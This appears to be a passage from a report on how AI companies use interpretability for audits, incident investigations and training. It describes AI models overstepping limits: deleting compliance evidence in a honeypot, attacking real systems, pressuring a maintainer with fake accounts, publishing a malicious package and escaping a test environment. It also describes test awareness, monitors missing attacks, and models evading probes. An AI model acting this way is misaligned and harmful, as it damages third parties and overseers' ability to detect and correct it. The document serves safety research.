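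None of these reasons depends on a benchmark score, so people will sometimes do auditing work even though there are no known correct answers to check it against. But the argument about incentives concerned researchers who need publications, while Anthropic's researchers have an employer that needs to know why its products misbehave.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from full reverse engineering during 2025. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had since looked for strange behaviour in transcripts from Gemini 3's training.

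### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

One of the best-documented safety uses of interpretability is a study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. In the model's system card, Anthropic says this was, to its knowledge, the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release.

The researchers noticed that the model mentioned being in a test more often as training went on. When it mentioned this, it rarely took harmful actions. They could have discarded those responses and counted only the rest, but this wouldn't have helped if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

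The researchers first compared the finished model with an earlier snapshot. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and measured which features had become more active on alignment tests. One set of the tests used honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and the feature whose activity increased most on these responded to fake or suspicious content. They measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't just reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

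They also exaggerated the effects of training on the model's choice of words. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the newer and older models give to a possible next word, the exaggerated score is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word whose score rose from 1 to 2 gets a score of 3. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, it mentioned a test where the ordinary model had treated the situation as real, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could have some awareness of a test without mentioning it.

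To see whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 14 activation directions that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and repeated the tests.

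| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been secretly sharing protected techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

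On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention tests less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions only to between 1% and 5%, or not at all. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so a direction chosen in advance would probably have had a smaller effect. In the sabotage test, a single changed response changes the result by two percentage points. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model that deleted the files had stopped suspecting a test or steering had impaired its reasoning.

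The researchers also ran a check without steering, using 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the SAE features predicted slightly better than chance which ones were misaligned. Test awareness therefore seems to affect unsteered behaviour too, but it explains only a small part of the variation.

Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. With its awareness suppressed, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. Recognising a test may remind it of its ethical principles. This is less worrying than scheming, but ordinary tests could still understate the risk of releasing the model. The results also suggest that much of the improvement was real, because the altered Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4.

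Nanda, whose team took the audit as its motivating case, gives SAEs too little credit by stressing that a direction from a single pair of prompts was enough. An SAE revealed the change during training, and its feature for fake or suspicious content was among the most effective directions in a separate set of 50 scenarios. However, the researchers had already noticed the problem from the model's written remarks, so they might have run the same experiment without an SAE.

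Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on a later Claude model and monitored SAE features to investigate cases in which the model deceived by omission. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Investigating what a model believed

Written reasoning was also central to an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

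In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, analysed the model's reasoning and asked it questions. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So neither its reasoning nor its answers show conclusively what it believed while acting.

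On the same day, Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Lindsey lists it among the investigations the interpretability team has invested in. Anthropic's earlier assessment of four other incidents, published in September, gives an idea of how much internal evidence can contribute.

In one of those incidents, a faulty set-up connected Mythos 5 to the internet during a hacking exercise. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first reported that the model had attacked real targets because it believed this, but later decided that the model's writing alone was not enough evidence for such a strong claim.

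The main evidence for the change of view came from behavioural experiments. Anthropic edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from points in the transcript. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully reduce the attacks, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the preceding context were also much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

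The analysis of activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. This agrees with the other evidence but would have been a poor basis for a conclusion by itself. Anthropic still relied mainly on reading what the model had done and written.

The incident also shows why a company might want better tools for examining a model's internals. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that read activations wouldn't depend on the model's explanation in the same way, though nobody has shown that it would have caught this attack. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's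 tests.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system that monitors the company's own use of its models. Probes on activations form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity and then by automated investigation. Probes have long been used as ordinary classifiers, so this is an example of a method with good task scores that is also used in safety work.

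Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. An increase in a company's auditing is therefore not evidence that its audits are good enough.

### Interpretability as a product

Companies also have commercial reasons to fund this research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that looking inside models might make it possible to block jailbreaks systematically. He also pointed out that customers don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Research that solved this problem could make models safer and bring in new customers.

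Goodfire sells interpretability more directly. It describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to understand, learn from and design AI systems. Its best-known product is Ember, which it launched in December 2024. According to a profile by the investor-run Contrary Research, Ember lets customers change a model's behaviour by directly controlling its internal features.

Goodfire also promotes interpretability for debugging. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic version of ChatGPT before its release, and Goodfire suggests that good internal tools might have helped them trace that impression to specific changes in behaviour and their causes. This auditing use is plausible but hypothetical.

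Goodfire's most disputed plan is to use interpretability during training. It announced the plan along with a funding round, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of the company's founders. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and try again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. The company wants to break each update into parts that people can understand and choose which parts the model learns.

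In a simple version, Goodfire takes an SAE feature with direction $d_k$ and activation $s_k(t)$ at token $t$, and compares it with the gradient $g(t)$, the signal that training uses to decide how to change the model:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_k(t)\,\big(d_k \cdot g(t)\big).$$

Suppose a text contains arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. For a token with gradient (0.2, 0.5), an arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2 would score 0.4. A pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 3 would score 1.5, so the text would affect the pirate feature more. A developer might want the model to learn the arithmetic but not the style. Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way, but that other algorithms work.

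Critics object that training against an interpretability tool eventually ruins the tool. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. The cycle of training and testing that Goodfire wants to replace also provides some assurance. Developers who don't use internal tools in training have less reason to fear that the model has learned to evade those tools. Others think that selecting parts of an update may differ from penalising what a detector finds, but it isn't clear whether the difference is enough to avoid this problem.

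Goodfire accepts that naive methods have this problem. In its work on reducing hallucinations, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training couldn't change the activations the probe read. The company reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but people can check hallucinations against the facts, while developers might have no independent way to notice if a model learned to hide a motive from a probe.

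As a safeguard, Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. The tests could be slower and more thorough, since developers need to run them only before release. But Goodfire points out that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information. Suppose two tools each miss 20% of hidden faults. Together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Goodfire describes all such solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

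The essay also gives a commercial case for scores. Goodfire finds most proposed interpretability benchmarks uncompelling because they measure proxies with no clear link to outcomes that matter. It would rather measure whether interpretability can make training produce a desired result, and then work to improve the score. The desired result could be fewer hallucinations or a weaker tendency to deceive, so the measure isn't necessarily a capability score. But, as with model editing, the developer has to specify the result first.

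### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence about how companies use interpretability comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published unflattering results, including the rise in misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 and its own mistaken account of the PyPI attack, which makes it less likely that the company reports only successes. But outsiders can't count the internal audits that found nothing or the findings that a company kept private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, and it lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

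Access to a model's internals affects which safety questions a group can investigate. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic could investigate further because it was able to suppress the relevant activations and repeat its tests. An outside group that can only send prompts to a model can't run that experiment.

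The access problem was worse after another incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and couldn't query the main model. The agents had successfully faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

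Henry also searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers didn't have access to the model either, so the lack of outside access was only part of the problem. Nobody could try interpretability tools on the model, though they might not have helped much, since Google DeepMind's team has found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models acting over long periods.

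Even ordinary testing by outsiders depends on companies' cooperation. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR's agreement for investigating the PyPI attack and related incidents gives it transcripts and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. This is much more than most researchers get, though Anthropic's description doesn't mention access to activations.

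Companies can share methods without sharing their models. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models. University researchers can use these to test whether the method works, but not to check what Anthropic reported about Claude Opus 4.6.

Limited access could also explain part of the shortage of auditing papers at conferences. A researcher with only an open model can measure segmentation, editing or steering as easily as a company can, but needs developers' permission to look for hidden faults in the most capable models. If that is an important obstacle, giving more outsiders access to those models' activations would help more than changing how reviewers judge papers.
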